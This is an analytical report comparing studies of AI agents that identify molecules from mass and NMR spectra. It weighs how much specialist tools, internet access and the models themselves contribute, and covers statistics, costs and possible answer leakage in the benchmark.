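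Each model made 300 attempts, but three attempts at the same spectrum are not independent. If a spectrum cannot distinguish two isomers, the agent may well choose the wrong one every time, and the second and third attempts add almost no information. Using 300 for n would therefore make the interval too narrow, at 94.4 to 98.4%.

A 97% success rate over 300 attempts means about nine failures. These could be three spectra that the agent failed three times each, which would suggest that there are a few spectra it cannot solve. They could also be nine spectra that it failed once each, which would suggest occasional slips that a scientist could catch by running the agent again. The correlation r between attempts at the same spectrum measures this difference. It is 1 if the attempts always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The 300 attempts give as much information about the success rate as 300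 / (1 + 2r) independent attempts.

| Correlation between attempts at one spectrum | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% interval at 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91.5 to 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 92.9 to 98.8% |
| 0 | 300 | 94.4 to 98.4% |

The first row treats each spectrum as the unit, which is the cautious choice and reduces the interval's lower bound by only about three percentage points. All three intervals apply only to spectra like those in the test, which came from listed compounds and had enough useful fragments.

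The difference between the no-access and skills conditions is far too large to be due to chance. Even if a model had got four of the 100 spectra right with no access, the upper end of its interval would be about 10%, while the lower end with the skills is about 92%.

The smaller gain over internet access alone is also unlikely to be due to chance. The best internet-only score was about 75%, with an interval of roughly 66 to 82%. The models faced the same 100 spectra in each condition, so comparing the results spectrum by spectrum gives stronger evidence. Suppose a model got 75 right with internet access alone and 97 with the skills. In the least favorable case, the three it missed with the skills were among the 75, so it solved 25 spectra only with the skills and three only without them. If the skills made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 36,000 tests.

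The test can't show which of the three models is best once they have the skills. Two models can be compared only on the spectra that one gets right and the other gets wrong, and if the models are equally good, each of those spectra is like a coin toss. A model with 97 correct answers missed only three spectra, so a model with a perfect score would do better on just those three. Three coin tosses all come out the same one time in four, so this would not be clear evidence that the second model is better. To meet the usual standard of one in 20, a model would have to get at least six spectra right that the other got wrong, with none the other way round.

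For the same reason, Flash may differ from the frontier models even though the test found no difference between them. Flash might have a true success rate of 93% and Carbon one of 98%, and both could plausibly score near 97% on 100 spectra. Over 10,000 similar spectra, Flash would then make about 700 errors and Carbon about 200, which would matter to anyone checking the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 96% and 98%, DeepMind would need to test each model on about 1,100 spectra. Harder spectra, on which the models failed more often, could also reveal a difference between them.

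## The case that specialist tools supply the ability

In DeepMind's test, the three Gemini models all scored under 4% on their own and about the same as each other once they had the skills. Brunck and colleagues credit the tools. According to 杨, they argue that identifying a molecule requires calculating exact masses, searching millions of compounds and simulating how bonds break, and that a language model cannot do all of this alone. They treat the models' low scores without the skills as proof that the models cannot reliably derive a structure from a list of peaks.

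Calculating masses and simulating fragments suit a program better than a language model. A model writes its answer a token at a time, and an error in the third decimal place can confuse caffeine with methyl glucoside. Simulating fragments requires the same precision many times over. Caffeine has 15 bonds between atoms other than hydrogen, which gives 105 ways to cut two of them and 455 ways to cut three. For 200 candidates of similar size, that makes 112,000 sets of cuts, each with masses to calculate. A program can work through them quickly, but a model that wrote out every calculation would reach Flash's limit of 64,000 tokens long before finishing.

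Searching is even harder to do without a tool. PubChem returns every structure it holds with a given formula. A model working from memory can list only the structures it recalls, and it cannot check what is missing. If it doesn't recall the right one, it has to build a structure from the fragments.

### Four language models working alone

Wang and colleagues measured how well language models identify molecules from mass spectra without tools. They gave the models peaks and molecular formulas from MassSpecGym, which has about 231,000 spectra of 29,000 molecules. They prompted the models to follow a chemist's usual steps: work out how many rings and double bonds the formula implies, pick out the main peaks, explain the losses, join the pieces and write down ten possible structures.

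The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3. None gave the correct structure for any spectrum, even with ten guesses. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their first answers averaged 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.08 for a program that generates molecules at random. DiffMS, a much smaller model trained on spectra, put the correct structure first for 2.3% of spectra and among its top ten for 4.25%.

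Nearly 94% of Claude's answers were valid molecules, but its reasoning contradicted its final structure in 73% of cases, for example by describing a ring that the structure didn't have. GPT-4o mini's reasoning contradicted its final structure in 92% of cases. Wang and colleagues print one model's ten answers for a small amine with the formula C4H11N. Three are repeats and two have one carbon atom too many. Only eight molecules have that formula, so ten guesses could have covered them all, but the model listed only five.

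Wang and colleagues report that almost none of the proposed structures had the formula given in the prompt, but eight of the ten in that example do, so their formula check may have been too strict. The low similarity scores do not depend on that check.

All four models date from 2024. A 2026 model did far better on spectra from the same benchmark, though only for some compounds.

### A test that adds one tool at a time

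Most tests of chemistry agents compare a full set of tools with none, so it is unclear which tool made the difference. In *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026) added tools to one model step by step. An earlier Claude model had solved structures from another kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, without tools, and they wanted to know whether a model could do the same with tandem mass spectra. All the researchers work for Matterworks, a Massachusetts company that builds AI models for mass spectrometry, and own shares in it.

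They also wanted to separate reasoning from memory. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so nobody outside can look up whether a model has read about a given molecule. Asher and colleagues used a substitute, the number of papers in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, that PubChem links to the compound. They chose 100 compounds from MassSpecGym's test set:

- 50 documented compounds, each with at least 100 linked papers, a common name and an entry in the medical subject headings that librarians use to index papers
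- 50 undocumented compounds, each with no linked papers, no such entry and only a systematic chemical name

Undocumented compounds are common. Of the 2,982 test compounds that Asher and colleagues could find in PubChem, 43% had no linked papers and only 9% had 100 or more.

The two groups had to be equally hard to identify from their spectra, or a difference in scores would mean little. Asher and colleagues dropped spectra with fewer than four fragment peaks, drew the 50 undocumented compounds at random and paired each with the documented compound closest to it in precursor m/z and number of peaks. The adduct matched in 48 of the 50 pairs and the instrument type in 41. They did not match collision energy, which had a median of 45 electronvolts for the documented compounds and 30 for the undocumented ones.

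The model was Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length. For each spectrum, it received the peaks, precursor m/z, formula, instrument and collision energy, and returned five structures in order of likelihood. It had no internet access and could not run its own code, so it could not search a database. The scorer ignored differences in spatial arrangement, such as those between mirror images.

Asher and colleagues gave Gemini three kinds of tool, each added to the ones before. Peak annotation assigns every peak a formula that fits within the formula of the whole molecule. Spectrum prediction takes a structure and returns the spectrum it should produce. A de novo generator takes the spectrum and returns a list of structures that might have produced it. They tried three generators in turn: FRIGID and MS-GPT, which are public, and LSM-GEN, which belongs to Matterworks. The agent with LSM-GEN also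 used Matterworks' own peak annotation program, so it differed from the other two in more than the generator.

Before calling any tool, the agent had to write down its own ranked guesses. If it later changed its answer, the prompt required it to name the peak, loss or tool result responsible. Asher and colleagues reasoned that once a model has read a list of plausible structures, it can no longer reconstruct what it would have proposed without the list.

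### Accuracy with each set of tools

The table gives Top-1 accuracy, the share of spectra for which the first-ranked answer was correct.

| Set-up | Documented | Undocumented | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 52% | 2% | 27% |
| with peak annotation | 62% | 2% | 32% |
| with spectrum prediction added | 56% | 2% | 29% |
| with FRIGID added | 68% | 12% | 40% |
| with MS-GPT added | 86% | 26% | 56% |
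| with LSM-GEN added | 80% | 38% | 59% |
| FRIGID alone | 24% | 6% | 15% |
| MS-GPT alone | 48% | 18% | 33% |
| LSM-GEN alone | 60% | 32% | 46% |

Without tools, Opus 5 identified 26 of the 50 documented compounds but only one of the 50 undocumented ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. LSM-GEN identified 16 of the undocumented compounds without help from a language model, so their spectra contained information that Opus 5 could not use. Asher and colleagues conclude that unaided language models are "retrieval engines" that recognize compounds they have read about.

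Some of the smaller differences may well be chance. Peak annotation raised the documented score by five compounds, and spectrum prediction then lowered it by three. FRIGID raised the undocumented score from one compound to six, which is also too small a gain to be sure of. MS-GPT and LSM-GEN clearly improved that score, to 13 and 19 compounds respectively.

### Why the checking tools did not help

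Peak annotation and spectrum prediction can only test a structure that somebody has already proposed. For example, an agent that proposes caffeine can get its predicted spectrum and compare the peaks with the measured ones. But the tools can at best rule out wrong structures if the agent never proposes the right one.

For documented compounds, Opus 5 often recalled the right structure from memory, so the checks had a correct answer to work with. For undocumented compounds, it almost never did. Its score on them stayed at 2% even when any of its five answers could count, so the cause was not that it ranked the right structure too low. Its first answers for these compounds were also far from correct, with an average similarity to the true structure of 0.31 without tools and no improvement with either checking tool. The average without tools for documented compounds was 0.66.

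A generator fills this gap because it can propose structures that the model has never read about, including ones that appear in no paper. It does this by using what it has learned from many spectra and structures about how the two relate. Across all the set-ups, at most 14% of errors came from ranking a correct structure too low. In nearly all the other errors, neither the agent nor its tools had proposed the correct structure.

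This finding supports only part of DeepMind's argument. Opus 5 identified no additional undocumented compounds with exact mass calculation, which is roughly what peak annotation provides, or with simulated bond breaking, which serves the same purpose as spectrum prediction. The support comes from the search through millions of compounds, which, like a generator, gives the model structures it would not have thought of.

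### How well the agent ranked the candidates

Opus 5 was good at choosing from a generator's list of structures. When the list included the correct structure, it ranked that structure first for 93 to 97% of documented compounds and 67 to 95% of undocumented ones, depending on the generator. The next table shows the counts for the 50 undocumented compounds.

| Generator | Correct structure on its list | Ranked first by the generator | Ranked first by the agent |
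|---|---|---|---|
| FRIGID | 6 | 3 | 6, including 2 not on the list |
| MS-GPT | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| LSM-GEN | 20 | 16 | 19 |

The agent with LSM-GEN missed only one of the 20 structures available to it, so better ranking could have added at most one more correct identification. To identify many more undocumented compounds, it would have needed a generator that produced better lists. This is the main reason Asher and colleagues conclude that further gains depend on the tools.

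The table also shows that the language model added little here. Its largest gain over a generator was four compounds, with MS-GPT. Even if the agent kept every compound that MS-GPT had ranked first, chance alone would produce a four-to-none split about one time in eight. There were no papers about these molecules to guide the ranking, so whatever skill the agent showed probably came from reasoning about the peaks and the tools' output.

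The agent often identified documented compounds that were missing from its tools' lists. It gave 20 correct structures that FRIGID had not proposed, 15 that MS-GPT had not and nine that LSM-GEN had not. The agent with FRIGID identified 34 documented compounds, although FRIGID's lists contained only 15 of them.

In DeepMind's test, a PubChem search by the correct formula could supply the candidates instead of a generator, and more reliably, because every test compound was in the database. If Gemini then chose as well as Opus 5 did from LSM-GEN's lists, it would be right about 95% of the time, close to DeepMind's reported 97%. The comparison is rough, because a formula search may return a long list of close isomers, and Mass Spec Skills also search spectral libraries. But it shows how an agent could score in the high nineties without being able to work out a structure on its own.

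### Spectra the model may have read

The training data could have included these compounds from PubChem as well as from papers. PubChem's pages for 31 of the 100 list, as text, the five strongest peaks of a measured tandem spectrum. If those pages were in the training data, the model may have been trained on fragment masses shown next to the compound's name.

On its own, Opus 5 identified 61% of the compounds with a spectrum on their page and 12% of the rest. The generators did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the first group's spectra were not simply easier. Among the documented compounds, Opus 5 likewise identified 72% of those with a spectrum on PubChem and 32% of those without.

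These percentages work out to 19 correct answers among the 31 compounds with a spectrum on PubChem. Eighteen of those 19 compounds were documented, so the other must be the one undocumented compound that Opus 5 identified without tools. Opus 5 therefore identified none of the 44 compounds that had neither papers nor a spectrum on their PubChem page.

PubChem's spectra cannot explain the whole difference, because 32% is still far above 2%. Published writing about a compound seems to help the model even when there are no peaks to memorize. Low scores on undocumented compounds may also explain why Gemini scored under 4% without access. Few molecules in a made-to-order catalogue are likely to have even one paper about them, let alone 100.

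### What the agent costs

Asher and colleagues estimated costs from Opus 5's August 2026 list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, plus the rental of a graphics processor for the tools. They regard these estimates as upper limits.

| Set-up | Cost per spectrum | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| FRIGID alone | $0.04 | $0.28 |
| MS-GPT alone | $0.04 | $0.11 |
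| LSM-GEN alone | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Opus 5 alone | $1.27 | $4.70 |
| with peak annotation | $1.58 | $4.94 |
| with spectrum prediction added | $1.57 | $5.42 |
| with FRIGID added | $1.52 | $3.80 |
| with MS-GPT added | $1.15 | $2.05 |
| with LSM-GEN added | $1.26 | $2.14 |

A correct answer from the agent therefore costs about twenty times as much as one from the generator alone. Analyzing 5,000 spectra would cost about $5,750 with the agent and MS-GPT, and about $200 with MS-GPT alone. The agent would identify more of them correctly, but each additional correct answer would cost nearly $5. With LSM-GEN, which leaves the agent less to correct, each additional correct answer would cost more than $9.

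Adding a good generator made the agent cheaper to run than the model alone. Opus 5 typically answered after three tool calls and wrote about a quarter less when it had a generator, because it no longer used its tokens to list and reject structures from memory. Gemini also wrote less when it had the skills, probably for a similar reason.

Asher and colleagues suggest that a laboratory first try library matching and database searches, then send most of the remaining spectra to a generator, and use the agent only for the few that matter most.

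### How far the evidence goes

Asher and colleagues varied the tools and kept the model fixed, so their experiment can show that tools matter but cannot rule out gains from a better model. They acknowledge that they tested one model at one date, that other models beat Opus 5 on some scientific tasks, and that they did not try other settings or larger token allowances. The experiment therefore does not fully support their claim that further gains depend on tools "rather than on the LLM itself".

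The token limit may have held the model back. Working alone, Opus 5 used up its 64,000 tokens before settling on an answer for 54% of the undocumented compounds and 32% of the documented ones. Asher and colleagues then told it to answer from the analysis it had already done. With LSM-GEN, it ran out of tokens for only 6% of the undocumented compounds, so some of the benefit of a generator could come from helping the model finish within the limit. More tokens might have raised the unaided score, but a better starting point may have helped more in cases where the model had found no plausible structure after 64,000 tokens.

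The generators also did worse on undocumented compounds, by a factor of roughly two to four, compared with a factor of 26 for Opus 5 alone. The generators do not use papers, so the two groups of compounds must differ in something besides written documentation. Asher and colleagues point to the simulated spectra that all three generators were trained on. The developers had removed the test molecules from this training data but left in close relatives. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the nearest relative of a documented compound had a median score of 0.90, against 0.82 for an undocumented one. Well-studied molecules tend to have many recorded variants, which gives a generator more similar molecules to learn from.

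Training on close relatives of the test molecules may also make the generators' results on undocumented compounds look better than they would on an unfamiliar kind of molecule. For FRIGID and MS-GPT, the developers removed only exact copies of the test molecules from the collection used to train the part that writes structures. Matterworks trained the same part of LSM-GEN on a smaller collection that also excluded close relatives, and LSM-GEN still did best on undocumented compounds.

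The number of linked papers is an imperfect guide to what a model was trained on, as Asher and colleagues also say. All 100 compounds are in PubChem, so Opus 5's training data may have included the structures of the undocumented ones. If it did, the model's 2% score would mean that training on a structure from a database is not enough for it to identify the compound from a spectrum.

Matterworks has a commercial interest in the conclusion that language models need specialist tools. It has not disclosed how LSM-GEN is built, so outside researchers cannot fully check the 38% score, the best on undocumented compounds. But the main finding does not depend on the company's product. With MS-GPT, which is public, the same agent identified 13 undocumented compounds, up from one, and more documented compounds than it did with LSM-GEN.

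## The case that the model contributes much of the ability

The experiment by Asher and colleagues followed up Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026), which reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify newly made molecules from their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra. Asher and colleagues describe Claude as working without tools. If a general-purpose model can do that without tools, Gemini's own chemical reasoning may account for more of the 97% than its unaided score of under 4% suggests.

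### Fifteen structures from NMR spectra

An NMR instrument holds a sample in a strong magnetic field and records the radio frequencies that the sample's atomic nuclei absorb. Each chemically distinct hydrogen or carbon atom gives a signal whose position, called the chemical shift, depends mainly on nearby atoms.

Kamber (2026), a chemist at Anthropic, tested Opus 4.7 on 15 problems in *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*. Kamber chose the compounds before running any model and took them from preprints posted after Opus 4.7's training cutoff, so the model cannot have memorized their spectra. Each problem included the molecular formula and the hydrogen and carbon signals. The model made three attempts at each problem and could propose up to three structures per attempt, ranked by likelihood.

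| Problems | Extra information | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 simpler molecules | none | 24 of 24 |
| 4 denser molecules | starting material | 12 of 12 |
| 3 denser molecules | starting material | 6 of 9 |

That makes 42 correct attempts out of 45, by an older model than the one that identified only 2% of undocumented compounds from their mass spectra. Kamber's counts do not show how often the correct structure came first among the three.

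Opus 4.7 could also predict a spectrum from a structure. On a separate set of 20 compounds, its predicted carbon signals were off by 1.37 parts per million on average, compared with 1.48 for the commercial program MestReNova. In NMR, parts per million is the scale for chemical shifts, and most carbon signals fall between 0 and 220. A model that predicts spectra this well can check its own guesses, whereas Asher and colleagues had to supply a separate program to do this.

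The seven denser molecules are weaker evidence, because the model was also given the structure of the starting material, the compound that chemists had converted into the unknown. This hint can remove most of the difficulty. For example, if an unknown came from caffeine and has the formula C7H8N4O2, the obvious explanation is that caffeine lost a methyl group, which leaves only theobromine, theophylline and paraxanthine to choose from. Anthropic gave the hint because the model could otherwise reason in loops and never settle on an answer.

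The unaided result therefore rests on eight molecules of only four types. By the Wilson formula, eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 68%, which would still be far above 2%. The estimate is even less certain because some of the molecules are related.

### Why NMR signals are easier to take apart

In NMR, the effects of neighboring groups on a signal roughly add up. The carbons of a plain benzene ring give a signal at about 128 parts per million. A nitro group raises the signal of the carbon it is attached to by about 20, and a methoxy group on the opposite side of the ring lowers that signal by about 8. 4-Nitroanisole has both groups, so the predicted signal for that carbon is 128 + 20 − 8 = 140, and the measured signal is about 141. A chemist who knows these effects can predict a molecule's signals one atom at a time.

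The fragments a molecule produces depend on its whole structure. Asher and colleagues point out that the charge can move before a bond breaks, atoms can rearrange, and several ways of breaking apart compete with one another. A small change in one part of the molecule can therefore alter what happens elsewhere. For example, theobromine readily loses water, which is not among caffeine's main losses, so a chemist cannot get theobromine's spectrum by subtracting the effect of a methyl group from caffeine's.

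NMR also gives more direct information about where groups are attached. Caffeine's three methyl groups have different surroundings and give three separate signals. Theophylline and paraxanthine each lack a different one of these groups, so a chemist can easily tell them apart by NMR.

Kamber's result is good evidence that a language model can reason from a measurement to an unfamiliar structure when the measurement divides neatly into parts, but poor evidence that Gemini could do the same from a bare list of fragments. The result may be more relevant to the later steps of the workflow, where programs have already labelled the peaks and the agent compares them with a few candidates.

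*Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) asked three Claude models to plan syntheses of four molecules, which three university laboratories had worked on but not published. The models' only tool was local code such as RDKit, and they had no access to the internet, the literature or reaction databases. All 12 attempts produced a complete plan, and one professor placed the plans "at the level of a first-year graduate student in synthetic chemistry". This is further evidence of chemical reasoning without a database, but the models were given a drawing of each molecule and did not have to identify it.

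### When tools lower a model's score

In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) considered the evidence from two early chemistry agents too narrow to show that tools were simply an improvement. ChemCrow gave a language model 18 tools, ranging from web search to reaction prediction, and *ChemCrow* reported that the agent substantially outperformed GPT-4 alone. Its developers had assessed it on 14 tasks, mainly about making compounds. Coscientist, published in 2023, let a language model run experiments in a remotely controlled laboratory, and its developers had assessed it on six tasks.

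Yu and colleagues built a larger agent with 29 tools, including a PubChem search, and ran it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the agent with the same models without tools on 700 specialized problems (50 from each of 14 tasks) and 386 exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the specialized tasks and all three sets of exam questions.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
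|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic name from a structure | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

Tools greatly raised the scores on these specialized tasks but lowered five of the six exam scores. A chemist reviewed the GPT-4o agent's mistakes and traced more than 99% of those on the specialized tasks to the tools. On the school and college questions, more than 90% were reasoning errors, such as misapplying a fact or picking the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output interferes with the model's reasoning about the question, and that a wrong output can override correct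 information the model already had.

The evidence of harm from their own agent is modest. Each drop in its score amounts to fewer than seven questions, while its one gain, on college calculations, amounts to about 12. The evidence is clearer for ChemCrow, which scored below the plain models in all six exam comparisons and cut GPT-4o's score on the school and college questions from 80.5% to 43.3%.

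Identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum is a specialized task, so these results suggest that tools should help a lot. They also suggest that the choice of model matters little once good tools are available. GPT-4o and Claude differed on reaction prediction when they worked alone, but with tools they scored within two points of each other on all three specialized tasks in the table. Similarly, the three Gemini models all reached about 97%. The best specialist programs, run without a language model, scored 78% on predicting reaction products and 42% on predicting starting materials, almost the same as the agents. None of DeepMind's three conditions ran the programs in a fixed order without Gemini, so its test cannot show how much Gemini added to them.

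However, naming a structure can take a single tool call, while identifying a spectrum takes a chain of them, in which the model must decide on the adduct, the formula and the database. This gives it more chances to make reasoning errors, and a stronger model should make fewer of them. This may be why Argon and Carbon did much better than Flash when they had internet access but had to devise their own method.

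Later work mostly found that tools help and that their quality limits performance. Li, Chang and colleagues wrote in *ChemAmp* (2025) that agents had learned to coordinate chemistry tools well but that the tools still limited their performance on individual tasks. One system that Asher and colleagues review, MetaboT, answers questions by querying a metabolite database. It answered 83.7% of 49 expert-written questions correctly, compared with 8.2% for GPT-4o alone.

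Weak comparisons may have inflated some of these gains. In the studies that Asher and colleagues reviewed, the models working without tools were GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a small fine-tuned model. Without tools, Opus 5 did far better than the 2024 models that Wang and colleagues tested, though almost entirely on well-documented compounds.

### How the choice of compounds affects the baseline

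Gemini's score without access depends on which molecules were in the test, and these came from Enamine's REAL catalogue. The catalogue now covers more than 94.5 billion products, according to BioSolveIT, a software company that offers it for computer searches. Enamine reaches this number by combining 202,620 reagents and building blocks through 173 standard reaction procedures. For example, a single reaction that joins any of 1,000 acids to any of 1,000 amines gives a million products.

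Most of these molecules exist only as entries in a computer file until a customer orders them. Making one takes three to four weeks and succeeds more than 80% of the time. *Virtual Screening Approaches towards the Discovery of Toll-Like Receptor Modulators* described an earlier version, with just over 20 million structures, as a virtual collection of novel compounds. Drug researchers search the catalogue by computer and order the most promising molecules. *An artificial intelligence accelerated virtual screening platform for drug discovery* describes such a search of REAL and a second library, and Enamine made the ordered compounds within five weeks.

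A paper like that puts a few REAL compounds in the literature, but most REAL compounds cannot be there. PubMed indexes roughly 40 million papers. Even if each were about a different REAL compound, fewer than one compound in 2,000 would have a paper.

Somebody had made and measured all 100 test compounds, so they are not a random sample of the catalogue. All of them were in PubChem, but PubChem also accepts listings from chemical suppliers, so an entry there does not mean the compound has appeared in a publication.

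The test compounds were therefore probably obscure, so Gemini's baseline is probably closer to the 2% that Opus 5 scored on undocumented compounds than to the 52% it scored on documented ones. This inference rests on how the catalogue works, and a count of the papers linked to the 100 compounds could overturn it.

Opus 5's scores give a rough idea of how much the choice matters. If d is the share of documented compounds in a test, the expected unaided score is:

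52% × d + 2% × (1 − d)

A score under 4% implies that d is below 4% of compounds. A test made up entirely of well-known drugs and hormones would give 52%, so tools could add at most 48 percentage points. In DeepMind's test, they added about 93 or more. Gemini's rates may differ from those of Opus 5, which was given the molecular formula. If DeepMind's prompt left the formula out, that could explain part of the low score.

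DeepMind still had a good reason to use obscure compounds. The agent could have identified famous ones from memory, which would have made the test a poorer measure of the skills.

### Recognizing a compound and reading its spectrum

Someone who credits the tools could reply that a 52% baseline would mean little, because recalling a famous compound is different from reading its spectrum. Asher and colleagues' comparison supports this reply, because a model that relied on the peaks should have done about equally well on their two matched groups. They also cite research showing that language models answer factual questions more accurately when more training documents mention both the question and its answer.

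A model may recall the right name from the formula alone. Many chemists who saw C8H10N4O2 would think of caffeine without looking at the spectrum. C7H8N4O2 is harder because it fits theobromine, theophylline and paraxanthine. A model that remembers all three can use its memory as a small structure database and the spectrum to choose among them.

A run with the formulas but no peaks would help distinguish between the two explanations. If Opus 5 still identified about half of the documented compounds, the spectra would contribute very little. A sharp fall in that share would mean that the model had been using the peaks to choose among compounds it remembered.

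Recall has limited practical value either way. Well-known compounds are the most likely to have a spectrum in a library, and a library match takes fewer resources and is better evidence than a language model's memory.

The reply is weaker against the NMR study because Opus 4.7 could not have remembered compounds that chemists first reported after its training cutoff. It may have remembered close relatives, but it still had to fit a new structure to the signals. Opus 5 also did some interpretation of this kind with mass spectra when it ranked the generators' structures for undocumented compounds. Gemini's score of under 4% mainly reflects how rarely it can propose an obscure structure on its own. With the skills, Gemini could get candidates from a database and had to judge which one fitted the spectrum, which the no-access condition barely tested.

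## How much of the gap comes from internet access and how much from the skills

In DeepMind's headline comparison, Gemini scored under 4% with neither internet access nor the skills, and about 97% with both. Because this comparison changes two things at once, the internet-only condition gives a fairer split of the gain between them. An IT之家 headline credited the skills with the whole difference, attributing the jump from 4% to 97% to a chemistry "add-on".

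### The split for each model

The table divides the gap into the points gained from internet access alone and the further points gained when DeepMind added the skills. Some entries are ranges because the no-access score could be anywhere from 0 to 4%.

| Model | Whole gap | Gained from internet access | Added by the skills | Internet's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argon and Carbon | 93 to 97 points | 63 to 75 points | 22 to 30 points | 68 to 77% |
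| Flash | 93 to 97 points | under 25 points | over 72 points | at most 26% |

So most of the gap for Argon and Carbon comes from internet access, and the headline comparison makes the skills look three to four times as valuable as they were. For Flash, at least 74% of the gap comes from the skills.

The skills may have helped partly by making runs faster. Runs of more than an hour counted as failures, and Flash wrote nearly four times as much per attempt without the skills. If many of its internet-only runs reached the time limit, a longer limit would have raised its internet-only score and reduced the share of the gap due to the skills. A count of how many failures were timeouts and how many were wrong structures would show how much this matters.

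The split also assumes that the agents could reach the same websites in both conditions. IT之家 uses the word "restricted" only for the internet-only condition. If agents with the skills could query a site that DeepMind had blocked for agents without them, some of the last 22 to 30 points would come from wider internet access.

### Why the split depends on the order

These figures come from adding internet access first and the skills second. Adding the skills first could give a very different split, but neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 reports results with the skills but no internet access.

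The skills would probably lose much of their value offline. Google DeepMind's *pubchem-database* (2026), a skill from the earlier Science Skills bundle, queries PubChem through a Python script, which retrieves nothing without a connection. If Mass Spec Skills work the same way, an offline agent could still clean a spectrum, calculate formulas and simulate broken bonds, but it would have to propose candidate structures itself. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, similar checking tools did not help Opus 5 identify any more undocumented compounds.

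If the skills alone left all three models at 4%, adding the skills first would gain nothing, and adding internet access afterwards would gain 93 points. The skills' contribution for Flash would then fall from over 72 points to zero, even though DeepMind's measured scores would be the same.

The order in which internet access and the skills are added would not matter if the skills added as many points offline as online. Argon and Carbon would then score roughly 22 to 34% with the skills alone, and Flash would score over 72%. Flash's score is hard to believe for a lightweight model identifying obscure molecules offline, unless the package came with its own structure database. The two effects therefore almost certainly interact. Internet access makes the right structure available, and the skills help the agent find and recognize it. For Flash, either one alone may add little.

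### Experiments that would separate the effects

The obvious missing test is one with the skills but without internet access. DeepMind could learn more by also testing the parts of the package and the kinds of access separately.

| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Skills, no internet | What the package adds to the model's own knowledge |
| Skills and a stored copy of PubChem, no internet | Whether candidates and programs are enough when the agent cannot look up a published spectrum |
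| Internet and the written instructions, no scripts | The value of the procedure |
| Internet and the scripts, no instructions | The value of ready-made software |

The stored copy fits easily on a laptop, since 100 million structures at about 50 characters each take up roughly five gigabytes. It should contain only the structures, because some PubChem pages also list measured peaks.

DeepMind could also start with the complete package and remove one tool at a time, which would measure how much the finished agent needs each tool. Asher and colleagues instead added tools one by one, so the value they found for each could depend on which tools the agent already had. DeepMind would also need to remove some tools in pairs. For example, a library search and a comparison of fragments might each be enough to identify caffeine, so the agent might fail only if it lost both.

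Small effects would be hard to detect with 100 spectra. Even if removing a tool caused no new successes, it would have to cause at least six new failures to stand out from chance. Each extra condition would also take another 300 attempts per model.

Scoring each stage separately would reveal more from the same runs. K-Dense compared an agent with and without the pyOpenMS skill over 250 runs covering four tasks: detecting signals, grouping adducts, measuring quantities and identifying compounds. For Mass Spec Skills, DeepMind could record whether the agent found the right formula, whether the right structure was among its candidates and whether it ranked that structure first. An agent that never retrieves the right structure needs different help from one that retrieves it but chooses an isomer instead.

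### What the agent can get from the internet

The most useful online resource is probably PubChem, where the agent could find every test compound among the candidates. This would explain why Argon and Carbon improved so much without any skills.

Flash presumably had the same internet access and still failed more than three-quarters of the time, so database access alone is not enough. Anthropic describes a similar problem in biology, where agents often lack a reliable way to query the databases they need, and small retrieval errors can invalidate everything that follows. DeepMind's PubChem script addresses part of this problem by handling the database's complicated response format and letting several agents query it safely.

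An agent with open internet access can also install software. RDKit, matchms and MetFrag are free to download, so a capable model could assemble much of the workflow itself. If DeepMind's restrictions blocked the download sites, the internet-only agents had to write their own programs, and part of the gain from the skills comes from having the software. If the agents could download freely, the gain comes more from knowing which programs to use and how.

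The agent might also have found the answer itself online, which would change the meaning of the 97% score altogether.

### Whether the agent could look up the answers

DeepMind probably restricted internet access to stop the agent from looking up MoNA's records, which name the compound that produced each spectrum. But neither news account says whether the restrictions also covered copies of those records.

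Copies are a concern because open spectra spread easily. For example, according to Neumann, the European and Japanese servers of MassBank, which is separate from MoNA, carry the same contributed records. The full MassBank collection is also on the code-sharing site GitHub, and institutions can run their own copies. The Enamine spectra may not have spread as far, but blocking one web address would not remove a copy held elsewhere.

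Some PubChem pages include measured peaks, which could also reveal the answer. An agent could open each candidate's page and find the one whose peaks matched those of the unknown molecule, without visiting MoNA. DeepMind could not simply block PubChem, because the agent needed it for the candidates.

The agent might have found the record through the skills, since they include searching spectral libraries. If the library contained the test spectrum, the search would compare the spectrum with itself and return a perfect similarity of 1. Removing only that record might not be enough, because another spectrum of the same compound at a slightly different collision energy could match almost as well. A strict test would require removing every spectrum of the 100 compounds from the library.

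The table shows how the meaning of the 97% score depends on what the agent could reach.

| Spectra within the agent's reach | What the 97% score would measure |
|---|---|
| The test spectrum or a copy of it | How reliably the agent finds a record that already contains the answer |
| Other spectra of the same compound | Ordinary library matching, which works only for compounds somebody has measured |
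| No spectra of the test compounds, but their structures in PubChem | How well the agent chooses among candidates by their fragments |

Only the last case supports the most valuable use of the skills, which is identifying the many compounds that are in structure databases but have no recorded spectrum.

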